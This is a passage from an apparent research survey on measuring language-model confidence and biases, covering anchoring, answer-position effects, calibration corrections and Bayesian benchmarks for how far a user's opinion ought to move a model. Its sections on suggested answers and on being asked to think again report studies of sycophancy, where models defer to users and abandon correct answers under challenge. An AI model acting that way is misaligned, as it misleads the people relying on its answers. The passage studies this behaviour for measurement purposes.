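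Nowak and colleagues propose replacing the letters with identical dashes and having the model write out its chosen option, which a separate program matches to the list. On ordinary benchmarks, this reduced the variance of accuracy across answer positions about threefold, with a small loss of accuracy. Dashes remove the preference for letters, but the options still have an order. Without letters, researchers also can't use the probability of a single letter as a confidence score. They must either count answers over repeated trials or use the probabilities of whole written answers, which brings back the effects of word frequency and length.

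## Measuring the effect of a suggested answer and of the asker's expertise

An asker's opinion may be evidence about the answer, unlike the letter beside an option. Someone who asks who directed a film and adds "I think it was Tarantino" may have seen it, so a model may be right to lower its confidence in Fincher. The shift is a bias only if it is too large or too small, so researchers need to know how large a reasonable shift would be.

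How large the effect should be depends on what the prompt adds. The asker may give an irrelevant number, such as the result of a roulette spin, before requesting an estimate. The asker may also state the answer they favour, or respond to the model's answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?"

### What an opinion is worth

Suppose a question has two options, and the asker names the correct one with probability r, whichever it is. If Fincher is correct, the asker names him with probability r. If Tarantino is correct, the asker names Fincher with probability 1 − r. By Bayes's rule, hearing "Fincher" multiplies his odds by r/(1 − r), and hearing "Tarantino" divides them by the same amount:

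new log-odds = old log-odds ± ln[r/(1 − r)]

Under the *testimony benchmark*, an asker who is right 70% of the time should raise or lower the log-odds of the model's confidence by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A confidence of 0.6 should rise to 0.78 if the asker agrees and fall to 0.39 if they disagree. An asker who is right half the time should have no effect, and one who is right only 30% of the time should lower the log-odds of the answer they name by 0.85.

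An asker's opinion is stronger evidence when a question has four options than when it has fewer. If the asker is right 70% of the time and spreads the errors evenly, they name each wrong option 10% of the time. Their opinion then multiplies the odds of the named option against each other option by 7, which adds 1.95 to the log-odds.

Most prompts don't state how reliable the asker is, so most shifts are hard to criticise on their own. A shift of 2.2 towards the asker's answer would be exactly right for someone who is right 90% of the time. Researchers can call it too large only if the prompt states the asker's reliability or if they compare it with the shift from another source. When reliability isn't stated, only its average estimated value matters for a single opinion. If a model's estimate is split equally between 50% and 90%, it should treat the asker as right 70% of the time.

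The benchmark also assumes that the asker's errors are independent of the model's. If both learned the answer from the same faulty web page, the asker's agreement is no further evidence that the answer is correct.

By the same reasoning, a number described as random in the prompt should not change the model's confidence. A challenge should lower confidence to the extent that the asker challenges wrong answers more often than right ones. If the asker challenges 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a challenge divides the odds that the model's answer is right by 3, so a confidence of 0.9 should fall to 0.75.

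### Random numbers

In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which people watched a wheel stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Psychologists call this pull towards an initial number *anchoring*.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured anchoring in the probabilities that six small open models assigned to answers. The largest model was Llama-2-7B. A typical prompt stated that a spinner had stopped at 10, asked whether the percentage of Asian countries in the UN was higher or lower than 10, and then asked for a guess. Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of each answer from "0%" to "100%", rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1, and took the probability-weighted mean of the answers as the model's estimate.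 The study used five questions with the anchors 10 and 65, and repeated them with other pairs of numbers 55 apart.

The higher anchor produced the higher estimate in 58 of the 60 combinations of model and prompt. With the anchors 10 and 65, the median difference across the models was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 in the original human experiment. Valencia-Clavijo warns against a direct comparison because the human figure comes from a single question. Individual shifts ranged from −5.9 to +53.3 points, and both extremes occurred in Llama-2-7B.

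The mean can shift because the whole distribution moves, or because the model sometimes copies the anchor and otherwise keeps its old distribution. Copying in 13% of cases would produce a shift of 7.15 points. Llama-2-7B's results look more like copying. After the anchor 65, its estimates for all five questions were between 61.5 and 65.8, and after 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90, they were each within 5.4 points of the anchor. After the anchor 10, they ranged from 18 to 67. The high anchors thus removed almost all the variation between questions, which is the item component of the model's scores.

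Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor text contributes to the log-probability of each answer, by adding it to every combination of the other parts of the prompt and averaging the changes. In the small model GPT-Neo, this contribution was lower for the high anchor in eight of ten prompts, even though the estimates rose. The two measures can differ because, for example, if the anchor raises the log-probability of all 101 answers equally, rescaling leaves the estimate unchanged.

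*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison that includes more capable models and tests irrelevant numbers separately from leading questions. The researchers placed an unrelated number before 40 questions, as in "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight. For 60 other questions, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than some value, such as 2,500 for the number of fjords in Norway. They sampled 100 answers per condition for most models and counted a question as anchored if the effect was statistically significant and above a minimum size.

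| Model | Anchored by an unrelated number | Anchored by a higher-or-lower question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.8% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 5.0% | 33.3% |

Unrelated numbers had little effect on the strongest models, but higher-or-lower questions still changed about a third of their answers. Some of that change may be reasonable, because people seldom ask whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords unless 2,500 is a plausible number, so the question carries some information. The number from the slot machine carries none, so it should have no effect.

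The figures for unrelated numbers also contain some noise. Huang and colleagues measured the size of the effect as the average relative difference between answers with and without the number, ignoring the direction of the difference. If answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 20% around a fixed mean, two of them differ by about 23% on average without any anchor, which exceeds the minimum of 20%. They trimmed the most extreme answers, which reduces this problem. The significance test also requires a difference in the mean, but the mean may have moved away from the anchor.

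Jhang avoided the ambiguity of the fjord question by stating where each number came from. Jhang presented the same number once as the output of an unrelated random generator and once as a value from a reliable reference source. When the number was attributed to the random generator, its average effects on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b were small. Only the small Qwen3-8B is known to have followed it almost fully. Current large models can thus come close to the benchmark of zero effect, at least for factual quantities.

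Some of this resistance comes from already knowing the answer. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew so many of the answers that Jhang downgraded their anchoring results to descriptive ones. A model that knows the exact answer should ignore even the reference source's number, which was wrong by a factor of 1.5. A small difference between the two sources' effects therefore does not prove that a model is insensitive to reliability.

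### Weakly held answers

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models*, found that models with low confidence are easier to anchor. According to the summary in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), a study of the internal circuits behind anchoring, a model that is confident in a wrong answer can resist an anchor, whereas an unsure model shifts towards it even if its original answer is right.

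Ordinary Bayesian updating produces the same pattern. Suppose a model's estimate of a percentage is 30, with a standard deviation of 20, and it treats the number 65 as a measurement with a standard deviation of 40. The weight on the new number is 20²/(20² + 40²), or 0.2, and the estimate rises by 7 points. If the original estimate has a standard deviation of 5 instead, the weight is 0.015 and the estimate rises by half a point. The model treats the new number as equally reliable in both cases, but the less certain estimate moves 13 times as far.

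A similar effect occurs with yes-or-no claims. Subtracting 0.85 from the log-odds lowers a confidence of 0.6 by 0.21 but a confidence of 0.99 by only 0.01, and only the first change reverses the answer. Greater susceptibility at low confidence is therefore compatible with a constant offset in log-odds. To show that low-confidence answers are more susceptible than a constant offset would make them, a researcher would have to find that their log-odds shift more.

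The pattern is some evidence for a graded internal state. If the model only copied the last number it had read, its confidence in the original answer would make no difference. The influence of a random number is still irrational, since the correct weight is zero at every level of confidence.

### Answers the asker favours

AI researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user *sycophancy*. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models short biographies of a user and found that the larger models tended to express the views such a user would hold. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added a suggested answer to reasoning questions. The suggestion lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the model's written reasoning rarely mentioned the suggestion. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that five AI assistants all tended to agree with users and often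 gave up correct answers when users questioned them.

These early studies mostly counted changed answers, which does not measure how much confidence shifted. A suggestion worth 0.85 reverses every answer held with confidence between 0.5 and 0.70, so a model that follows the benchmark exactly could lose a lot of accuracy when the suggestions are always wrong. An experimenter who only suggests wrong answers has a reliability of zero, but the model has no way to detect this.

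*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) measured how much advice changed models' confidence and compared this with an ideal Bayesian observer. Models answered a question and then received advice of varying accuracy. In the conditions that hid the model's first answer, supporting advice changed confidence on average 1.095 times as much as it would have changed the ideal observer's, and opposing advice changed it 2.58 times as much. If those ratios held for a confidence of 0.6 and an adviser who is right 70% of the time, agreement would raise the confidence to 0.80 (the ideal is 0.78) and disagreement would lower it to 0.06 (the ideal is 0.39).

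Misjudging the adviser's accuracy cannot explain this asymmetry, because any single value of r produces equal shifts up and down. A different assumption about advisers could explain part of it. If a polite adviser endorses 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1.8, while disagreement divides them by 5, so disagreement should carry more weight than agreement. Advisers in real conversations may well behave this way. But when an adviser has a stated accuracy that holds equally for both options, a model that still reacts much more strongly to disagreement is departing from the benchmark.

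Sanz-Guerrero (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that presenting a model's own answer as the user's reduces its overconfidence and improves calibration by up to 26%. Sycophancy would be expected to have the opposite effect, making the model more confident in the user's answer. By the testimony benchmark, too, confidence should be higher when the answer comes from the user. A user who independently reaches the same answer provides some evidence for it, whereas the model's own earlier answer adds nothing to the evidence the model already had. The better calibration is useful, but the evidence does not justify lowering confidence because the answer is attributed to the user.

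Separating deference to the user from a response to evidence requires comparing the user's opinion with the same opinion from another source. *BASIL* (2025) asks a model for a probability three times: with no outside opinion, with the opinion of an unspecified third party, and with the same opinion stated by the user. It then measures the changes in log-odds. For example, if the probabilities are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the log-odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39. The third party's opinion raises the log-odds by 0.44, and attributing it to the user raises them by a further 0.54. If the model has no reason to think the user is better informed than the third party, the extra 0.54 is deference.

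*BASIL* also compares each probability with the one that Bayes's rule requires and records whether the user's opinion increases the error. The two measures can disagree because a model whose initial probability is too low may move closer to the correct one by deferring to a user who happens to be right. A smaller error therefore does not show that the model weighed the opinion correctly.

### Does confidence follow expertise?

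To test whether a model takes account of the asker's expertise, a researcher can state several values of r and fit a line to the shifts towards the asker's answer:

shift = a + b × ln[r/(1 − r)]

The benchmark requires a = 0 and b = 1. Suppose a model moves by 0.8 towards the answer suggested by an asker who is right half the time, and by 1.2 if the asker is right 90% of the time. Then a is 0.8 and b is 0.18, so the model moves towards any asker's answer, and the size of the move depends little on the asker's accuracy. An asker who is right only 30% of the time is a demanding test, because the model should then move away from the suggested answer, while deference would move it closer.

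Descriptions such as "I'm a film historian" don't specify how often the asker is right. The researcher could ask the model in a separate conversation how often film historians are right about such questions and use its reply as r. This tests whether the model uses its own estimate of expertise, even if that estimate is wrong.

Jhang also made a coarser comparison between worthless and informed recommendations. In 32 everyday decisions, models gave the probability that one of two options was better for a person. The prompt described one option as the person's current arrangement, chosen at random; as a default, also chosen at random; or as the recommendation of an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances. The adviser's recommendation moved the probability by at least 5 percentage points in every model, but no test confirmed that calling an option the current arrangement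 or the default had an effect.

The models therefore distinguished between informed advice and chance, as they should. But failing to confirm an effect does not prove that it is zero, and 5 points is a low threshold. If an option's probability would otherwise be 0.5, an adviser who is right 52.5% of the time would justify a difference of 5 points between advice for and against it. The prompts did not state the adviser's accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether the models gave the advice the right weight.

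In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) varied the reliability of a written source rather than that of the asker. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with passages that all contained the correct answer. Some passages cited an authoritative source and others an anonymous post. Other pairs contrasted detailed with vague evidence, recent with older findings, and controlled experiments with a witness's observation. With the stronger evidence, the models stated significantly higher confidence and repeated the same answer significantly more often, but their token probabilities were not significantly higher.

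This difference between readouts matters to anyone who treats token probabilities as the closest measure of credence. The models may have registered the source's reliability, but with an effect only on the confidence they stated in words. Or the token probabilities may have been so near 1 that they had little room to rise. Average probabilities cannot distinguish these explanations, and log-odds would help.

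Kim and colleagues also tested explanations that support the right answer with only a guess or a vague memory. On the science questions, these raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67% to 85%, but its stated confidence fell from 0.851 to 0.835. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, with accuracy going from 73% to 88% and confidence from 0.925 to 0.902. The models often adopted the suggested answer without becoming more confident. This may be sensible when a model has no strong preference among the answers, since even a poor source can then make one answer the most likely.

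Irrelevant passages lowered stated confidence in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, though they should have had no effect. On the science questions, confidence fell from 0.851 to 0.714 in GPT-3.5 and from 0.925 to 0.861 in GPT-4o. In log-odds, these drops are about 0.8 and 0.7, nearly as large as the drop that would be correct if an asker who is right 70% of the time disagreed with the model's answer. Confidence changed less when the passages came from a very different field, such as arithmetic problems with science questions.

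These figures are rough measures of a shift in credence, because they describe confidence in whatever answer the model gave. Suppose a model answers "mitochondria" with confidence 0.9, then reads a misleading passage and answers "chloroplasts" with confidence 0.8. The measured confidence has dropped by only 0.1, but the model's confidence in "mitochondria" has fallen from 0.9 to at most 0.2. To apply the testimony benchmark, a researcher has to measure the model's confidence in the same answer under every prompt.

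### Changing an answer when asked to think again

In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 at a temperature of 0 on 187 questions about causation, 250 about the validity of arguments, and 46 statistical puzzles. After each answer, they asked the model to think again and recorded whether it kept its answer.

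The wording of the request made a large difference. The simple version was "Please think again carefully." In a more neutral version, the researchers explained that they always ask for a double-check. In some trials, the neutral request followed a question about the model's confidence. The table shows the share of first answers that each model kept on the causal questions.

| Model | Simple request | Neutral request after a confidence question |
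|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 98% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 39% | 65% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 13% | 98% |

Stated confidence was usually much higher than accuracy. On the argument questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gave every answer a confidence of 100%, although about a third were wrong. Pawitan and Holmes infer from this overconfidence and the effect of the wording that the models have no "internally coherent sense of confidence".

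The effect of the wording alone does not support this inference. A request to think again may act like the prompt constants in Smolin and Wilder's formula, which shift a model's answers without changing the belief behind them. For Mistral, the rise from 13% to 98% is a shift of 5.8 in log-odds. Even a shift this large is compatible with a stable credence if Mistral most readily gives up the answers it is least sure of.

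In Pawitan and Holmes's data, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, the only models in this part of the analysis, consistently kept a larger share of their answers when the probability of the answer's key word was higher. This held under all three requests, though the strength of the relation varied. Models also kept more of the answers for which they stated high confidence. After the simple request, GPT-4o kept 93% of answers with a stated confidence of at least 95 and 77% of the others. GPT-4-turbo kept 42% and 27%, and Mistral 16% and 0%, although these two differences were only marginally significant. The models stated their confidence in a separate session, so they were not just staying consistent with a number they had recently given.

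A request to think again may also be evidence that the first answer was wrong. Pawitan and Holmes note that it can give the impression that the asker wants a different answer. People often say "think again" because they have seen a mistake, so a model trained on human conversations could reasonably lower its confidence. The neutral wording weakens this implication, and the models changed fewer answers in response to it.

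But some of the changes are too large for this defence if token probabilities are credences. The median probability of the key word was above 0.995 in most cases. To bring a credence of 0.995 below 0.5, the asker would have to challenge wrong answers at least 199 times as often as right ones. If the credence was instead close to the models' actual accuracy of about 0.7, a ratio of about 2.3 would be enough. The changes may therefore be reasonable if token probabilities greatly overstate the models' credences.

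The results on the argument questions fit a stable credence less well. Mistral changed 98% of its right answers and 99% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 68% to 33%. When a model changes nearly every answer, whether it keeps a particular one carries almost no information about its confidence. A model with no credence would behave this way, but so would a model that treated the request as an instruction to give the other answer.

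Disagreements between different reports of confidence are better evidence for Pawitan and Holmes's conclusion. When they asked for fair betting odds on the causal questions, GPT-4o offered even odds, which imply a confidence of 0.5, for 55% of its answers. After giving even odds in a shorter version of the prompt, it kept 96% of its answers when asked to reconsider. Pawitan and Holmes suspect that GPT-4o misunderstood the question about odds. If it did, the mismatch shows that it failed to convert confidence into odds, but doesn't show whether it had a level of confidence to convert.

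The inference from changed answers is therefore too strong. The experiments refute *noise only*, because the prompts have average effects that repetition would not remove. They also show that whether a model keeps its answer is a poor measure of its absolute confidence. They do not refute a shared component, and the relation with token probability supports one for the two OpenAI models. All three models date from 2024, so the effects may differ in size in current models.

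### A changed credence or a polite answer

A model that says "You may be right, it was Tarantino" may have lowered its credence in Fincher, or it may be agreeing out of politeness. One could check this with a person by asking again later, in private. The check does not transfer directly to a language model, because a new conversation normally removes the asker's opinion from the prompt, and the score returns to its original level either way.

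The suggestion therefore has to remain in the prompt while the question changes. After the asker suggests that Tarantino directed *Fight Club*, a researcher could ask which other films its director made. A model that now believes the suggestion should be more likely to mention *Pulp Fiction* than one that was only being polite. But Tarantino's name may make *Pulp Fiction* more likely by association alone, so a control prompt should mention him without giving any opinion about *Fight Club*. Only an increase in the probability of *Pulp Fiction* over that control counts as evidence that the model's credence changed.

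A crossed design can separate the explanations more directly. The prompt attributes the opinion either to the asker or to a stranger who will never see the reply, and it states that this person is right either 50% or 90% of the time. The table gives the shift in log-odds that each explanation predicts if it accounts for the whole effect, where d is any fixed amount.

| Source of the opinion | Changed credence | Politeness to the asker | Echo of the named answer |
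|---|---|---|---|
| Asker, right 50% of the time | 0 | d | d |
| Asker, right 90% of the time | 2.2 | d | d |
| Stranger, right 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | d |
| Stranger, right 90% of the time | 2.2 | 0 | d |

Real results are likely to reflect both politeness and learning from testimony. Politeness may also increase with the asker's expertise, because people defer more to experts, which makes it look like learning from testimony. The stranger's opinion is then the better test, since there is nobody to please.

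Politeness and learning also have different effects on answers that the model is sure of. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) assumes that each response either reports the model's private signal or, with probability λ, repeats the user's view. A model that would otherwise affirm a claim with probability p then affirms it with probability (1 − λ)p if the user denies it and λ + (1 − λ)p if the user affirms it. The difference between these two probabilities is λ, so a researcher who accepts this assumption can calculate p without a neutral prompt.

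With λ at 0.3 and p at 0.6, a user who denies the claim lowers the probability to 0.42. A Bayesian who trusted the user to be right 67% of the time would make the same change. With p at 0.95, the polite model drops to 0.67, because it still repeats the user's view 30% of the time, while the Bayesian drops only to 0.90. Large shifts in near-certain answers therefore suggest politeness, and shifts that are nearly constant in log-odds suggest a change of credence.

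The calculation assumes that λ doesn't depend on the model's private signal. Owusu and Feldman give some reason to doubt this, since they found that confident models resisted numerical anchors. If models are also less polite when they are sure, the pattern moves closer to the Bayesian one, and the comparison loses much of its power to distinguish politeness from Bayesian updating.

Researchers can also ask the model to disregard what it was told. Jhang tested this instruction with outcomes instead of opinions. Models read how an everyday situation had turned out, then were asked to ignore the outcome and judge its probability from the situation alone. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the outcome a slightly lower probability than when they had not been told it. Removing the instruction to ignore the outcome raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates by 3.9 percentage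 points. Such an instruction may therefore make a model overcorrect, so researchers should not treat its answer as the credence it had before the suggestion.

Researchers can also offer a reward for accuracy. In experiments with people, participants then give up real money if they answer politely but falsely. Promising a language model money only adds text to the prompt, and this text may itself affect the score, as mentioning a bet did for many of the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's experiments. A fair comparison would add the same promise to both the neutral and the suggestive prompt and check whether the difference between their scores shrinks. If it does, politeness probably caused part of the difference. Otherwise, the suggestion may have changed the model's credence, or the promise may not have worked as an incentive.

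Training can provide a reward that actually affects the model's answers. Rewarding correct answers teaches the model to predict the truth, which may change the credence the researcher wanted to measure. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* instead uses a Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that economists designed to reward honest opinions when nobody can check the answers. It treats several responses to the same prompt as a group of respondents and relies on each response carrying information about the others. If every response repeats the user's view, the responses contain none of the respondents' private information, and the score cannot identify honest answers. Even when the method succeeds, the more candid answers come from a newly trained model. They are evidence about the original model's credence only if the training changed what the model reports without changing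 what it believes.

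## Testing whether a bias is the same for every question

Suppose a model's log-odds are 0.8 lower on every question in a set when the asker expresses doubt than when the asker doesn't. A researcher can estimate this shift from some of the questions and add it back on the others, and one credence per question then accounts for the scores under both prompts. If the doubt instead lowers the log-odds by 2 on some questions and raises them by 0.5 on others, no single correction works, and the model may rank the same claims differently under the two prompts.

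### What a constant offset looks like

A constant offset in log-odds moves probabilities near 0.5 much further than those near 0 or 1, so unequal changes in probability do not prove that a bias varies. Equal changes can also hide variation. A drop from 0.60 to 0.50 is a shift of 0.41 in log-odds, while a drop from 0.99 to 0.89 is a shift of 2.50.

When the score is a stated percentage, log-odds magnify rounding error near 0% and 100%. A reply of "99%" covers 98.5% to 99.5%, a range of 1.1 in log-odds, compared with 0.04 for a reply of "50%". Rounding can therefore make shifts in near-certain replies look erratic even when the offset is constant. A researcher can treat these replies as ranges or run the test on claims of moderate confidence.

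### Measuring the spread of the shifts

The test starts with a subtraction. For each item, the researcher averages the log-odds under each prompt and takes the difference, Δ. If the offset is constant, the values of Δ differ between items only because of noise. With n scores per prompt and a standard deviation of σ for a single score, noise gives Δ a variance of 2σ²/n. Whatever variance remains belongs to the item-specific deviation g:

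variance of g = observed variance of Δ − 2σ²/n

With 200 questions, ten scores per prompt and a σ of 0.6, noise contributes 0.072 to the variance of the measured shifts. If those shifts average −0.8 and have a variance of 0.25, the estimated variance of g is 0.25 − 0.072 = 0.178, and its standard deviation is 0.42. The test statistic for significance is the ratio of observed to expected variance multiplied by the number of questions minus one, which is 691 here. Noise alone would give about 199, with a standard deviation of 20.

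With enough questions, even trivial variation in the shift between questions is statistically significant, so the size of the variation matters more than its significance. If g follows a normal distribution here, 95% of the true shifts lie between about −1.6 and 0, so the asker's doubt lowers confidence on nearly every question, but by very different amounts.

Token probabilities hardly change when a researcher reads them twice from the same prompt, so σ is close to zero and any variation between questions would count as evidence against a constant offset. A fairer baseline is the variation between two neutral wordings of the same question. Potash used rewordings this way, and most of the remaining inconsistency varied from item to item.

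The next step is to look for features that predict the shifts, such as topic, difficulty and initial confidence. Initial confidence can appear to predict the shift even when it doesn't, because the error in the first score also enters the difference. If a score is too high under the neutral prompt, the shift to the second prompt looks too negative. With a variance of 4 for the credences and 1 for the errors, a regression of the shift on the first score has a slope of −1/5 even when the offset is constant. A claim that scores 3 above the average then appears to drop by an extra 0.6. Measuring initial confidence with a separate set of neutral scores avoids this problem.

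Finally, the researcher fits the regression on half of the questions and predicts the shifts in the other half. In the example, predicting the average shift for every question leaves a typical error of 0.50. A regression that fully captured the interaction would reduce this to 0.27, the error from noise alone, while one that had only fitted noise would leave it at 0.50 or more. Random halves contain the same subjects, so the researcher must hold out whole subjects to claim that an offset carries over to new ones.

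### What one threshold can show

Zhao and colleagues concluded that majority-label, recency and common-token bias typically cause a simple shift in GPT-3's output. They illustrate this with the film-review prompt on which GPT-3 reached 94% accuracy with a threshold of 0.68 for "positive". That threshold looks like a constant offset of 0.75 in log-odds.

The result is weaker evidence than it appears, because accuracy at the best threshold depends only on how the model ranks the reviews. If the scores followed s = 0.75 + bθ, the best threshold would be 0.68 for every positive slope b, even one that tripled the effect of each review's text or cut it to a third. High accuracy shows that few negative reviews scored above positive ones, but not that the prompt shifted every review's score by the same amount.

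Reordering the examples in a prompt is a better test. GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% across orders of the same four examples. If reordering only shifts every question's score by the same amount, each order should reach the same accuracy at its own best threshold, and the best thresholds should differ by that amount.

### Subtracting the score of an empty input

Contextual calibration follows from Bayes's rule, which splits the log-odds of "positive" after reading a text x into two terms:

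log-odds = ln[P(x | positive)/P(x | negative)] + ln[P(positive)/P(negative)]

The first term is the evidence in the text. The second is the model's leaning before it reads the text, which depends on the prompt. An input with no content should be equally likely under both labels, so its evidence term is zero and its score equals the leaning. Subtracting that score from the score of a real review leaves the evidence. To reduce the influence of any one input, Zhao and colleagues averaged the label probabilities the model gave for the inputs "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string.

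The last step of the calculation also affects the confidence score. The subtraction is exact only if the researcher rescales the corrected probabilities to sum to 1. The general formula in Zhao and colleagues' paper applies a softmax instead. Both methods choose the same label, but if "N/A" scores 0.618, a review that scores 0.95 is corrected to 0.92 with rescaling and 0.80 with the softmax.

The method assumes that the empty input carries no evidence and that the bias is the same for every text. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, worked out when adding a constant is enough to correct a model's log-odds. The error in the log-odds has two parts. One comes from errors in the model's estimate of how common each label is, and this part is the same for every text. The other comes from errors in its estimate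 of how strongly a given text favours one label, and this part generally varies from text to text. Contextual calibration and its successors correct only for a constant error.

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) makes a similar assumption. It models the log-ratios of the answers as u + δ_i + η, where u is a bias common to all prompts, δ_i is the evidence that prompt i supplies and η is noise. If the bias is stronger on some topics, δ_i or η absorbs the excess, so fitting this equation cannot show that the bias is constant.

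### Offsets that change with the subject

In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) give the clearest evidence that the bias is not the same for every question. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, strings of random words and asked whether each was hate speech or neutral. The model favored neither label when the strings were random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 (log-odds of 2.94) when the words were drawn at random from the dataset's tweets. Fei and colleagues call this *domain-label bias*. On film reviews, the source of the random words made no such difference.

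Their correction, domain-context calibration, replaces "N/A" with 20 strings of random words from the dataset, each as long as the average text there. The table gives average macro-F1 scores on three sets of tweets, labelled for hate, irony and offensive language.

| Model and number of examples | Uncorrected | Empty input | Random words from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
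| GPT-J, eight | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3, none | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3, eight | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

When the prompt contained no examples, subtracting a constant estimated from an empty input gave much worse results than leaving the scores alone. Domain-context calibration succeeded, even though it also subtracts a single constant from the scores for every text in a dataset. This shows that the offset differs between subjects, but it could still be the same for every text within a subject.

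Another experiment suggests that the offset also varies within subjects. Fei and colleagues took the longest and shortest tenths of the texts in each dataset and corrected for the offset using random strings of different lengths. The correction worked better with long strings for long texts and with short strings for short texts, so a text's length helps predict its offset.

Whether the preference for "hate" is a bias depends on the standard used to judge it. The dataset contains nearly equal numbers of hateful and neutral tweets, so a leaning of 2.94 is a large error relative to the correct labels. But the model isn't given the proportions, and a jumble of words from such tweets probably includes insults. A person who read the jumble might also think the original text was hateful. Subtracting 2.94 makes the model's labels more accurate, but it may also remove part of the model's credence.

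Empty inputs cause another problem when a task involves two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM 2 on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. With "N/A" in both places, the two texts matched, and the model leaned towards "entailment", the label for a sentence that contains the answer. Using random words instead also gave a misleading estimate of the model's bias.

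Batch calibration avoids artificial inputs by subtracting the average score over a batch of real ones. If each score is θ + d, the average is the mean of θ plus d, and subtracting it leaves

s − mean(s) = θ − mean(θ)

The correction removes the offset whatever its size, but it also removes the average credence. If a model's credences in a set of mostly true claims have average log-odds of 1.2, the correction lowers a credence of 0.6 to 0.31. The method is therefore better suited to balanced classification tasks than to studying credences.

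Batch calibration offers a quick test of whether a bias is constant. If two prompts differ only by a constant offset, each item's centred score (its score minus the prompt's average) should be the same under both, apart from noise. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of batch calibration with contextual calibration is less useful for this purpose, because both methods add a constant in log-odds, as Gundem and colleagues show. Zhou and colleagues describe contextual calibration as rotating the boundary between two labels and batch calibration as shifting it, but that contrast depends on plotting probabilities instead of log-odds.

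### Bias that survives the correction

The largest of these comparisons, *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024), tested ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 tasks. It measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across labels, divided by overall accuracy. For example, a model that gets 90% of "yes" cases and 30% of "no" cases right, with equal numbers of each, has a standard deviation of 0.3 and an overall accuracy of 0.6, so its bias score is 0.5. Llama-2 models scored 0.6 or more with at most two demonstrations and around 0.4 with eight.

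Contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all, and it made the bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models. Domain-context calibration helped in many settings but mostly failed for instruction-tuned models given eight or more demonstrations. Reif and Schwartz suspected that placeholders and jumbled words are unlike anything in the instruction-tuning data.

They therefore estimated the constant from the demonstrations. Their method removes one demonstration at a time, has the model label it using the others, and averages the resulting probabilities so that each label counts equally. With 8 or 16 demonstrations, this worked far better than the other two corrections. All three subtract a constant, so the earlier failures were at least partly due to bad estimates of that constant and can't be blamed entirely on the assumption that the bias is constant.

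Accuracy still differed considerably between labels after the better correction. This could be because the offsets vary between questions, or because one label is harder to recognise. For example, an unbiased model may identify most factual statements but miss most ironic ones. Researchers can separate these causes by measuring the same questions under two prompts, but not from accuracy by label alone.

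### Corrections with a slope

Gundem and colleagues compared a constant correction, b, with one that first multiplies the model's log-odds by a slope, w, as the fuller recalibration of medical predictions does. To estimate b and w, they had the model label some of the demonstrations, using others as examples, and compared its predictions with the correct labels. Across nine datasets and three models with about 7 billion parameters, the full correction averaged 11.1 macro-F1 points higher than the uncorrected models and 7.1 higher than batch calibration. A version with w fixed at 1 also beat the older methods, but less clearly, so part of the gain comes from a better constant and the rest from the slope.

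The most extreme slope came from Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct on film reviews with five grades. For "negative" against "very negative", the average estimates were w = −0.19 and b = −1.29. Log-odds of 2 then become −1.67, and log-odds of −2 become −0.91. The correction reverses the model's ranking and shrinks a gap of 4 to 0.76, so it nearly ignores the model's distinction between the two grades. Accuracy on the dataset rose from 24% to 44%.

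This slope comes from comparing the model with the correct labels, so it may only reflect errors about the reviews that the model makes under every prompt. Testing for a constant offset requires the slope between scores for the same items under two prompts, as in Smolin and Wilder's formula. If that slope differs from 1, a constant correction is not enough.

### Position bias and close comparisons

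Studies of language models as judges often find that the order of two answers affects the verdict most when the answers are similar in quality. *DIAL* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Shi and colleagues as finding that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. A constant offset would produce the same pattern in the verdicts, so the pattern doesn't show that the bias itself varies between questions.

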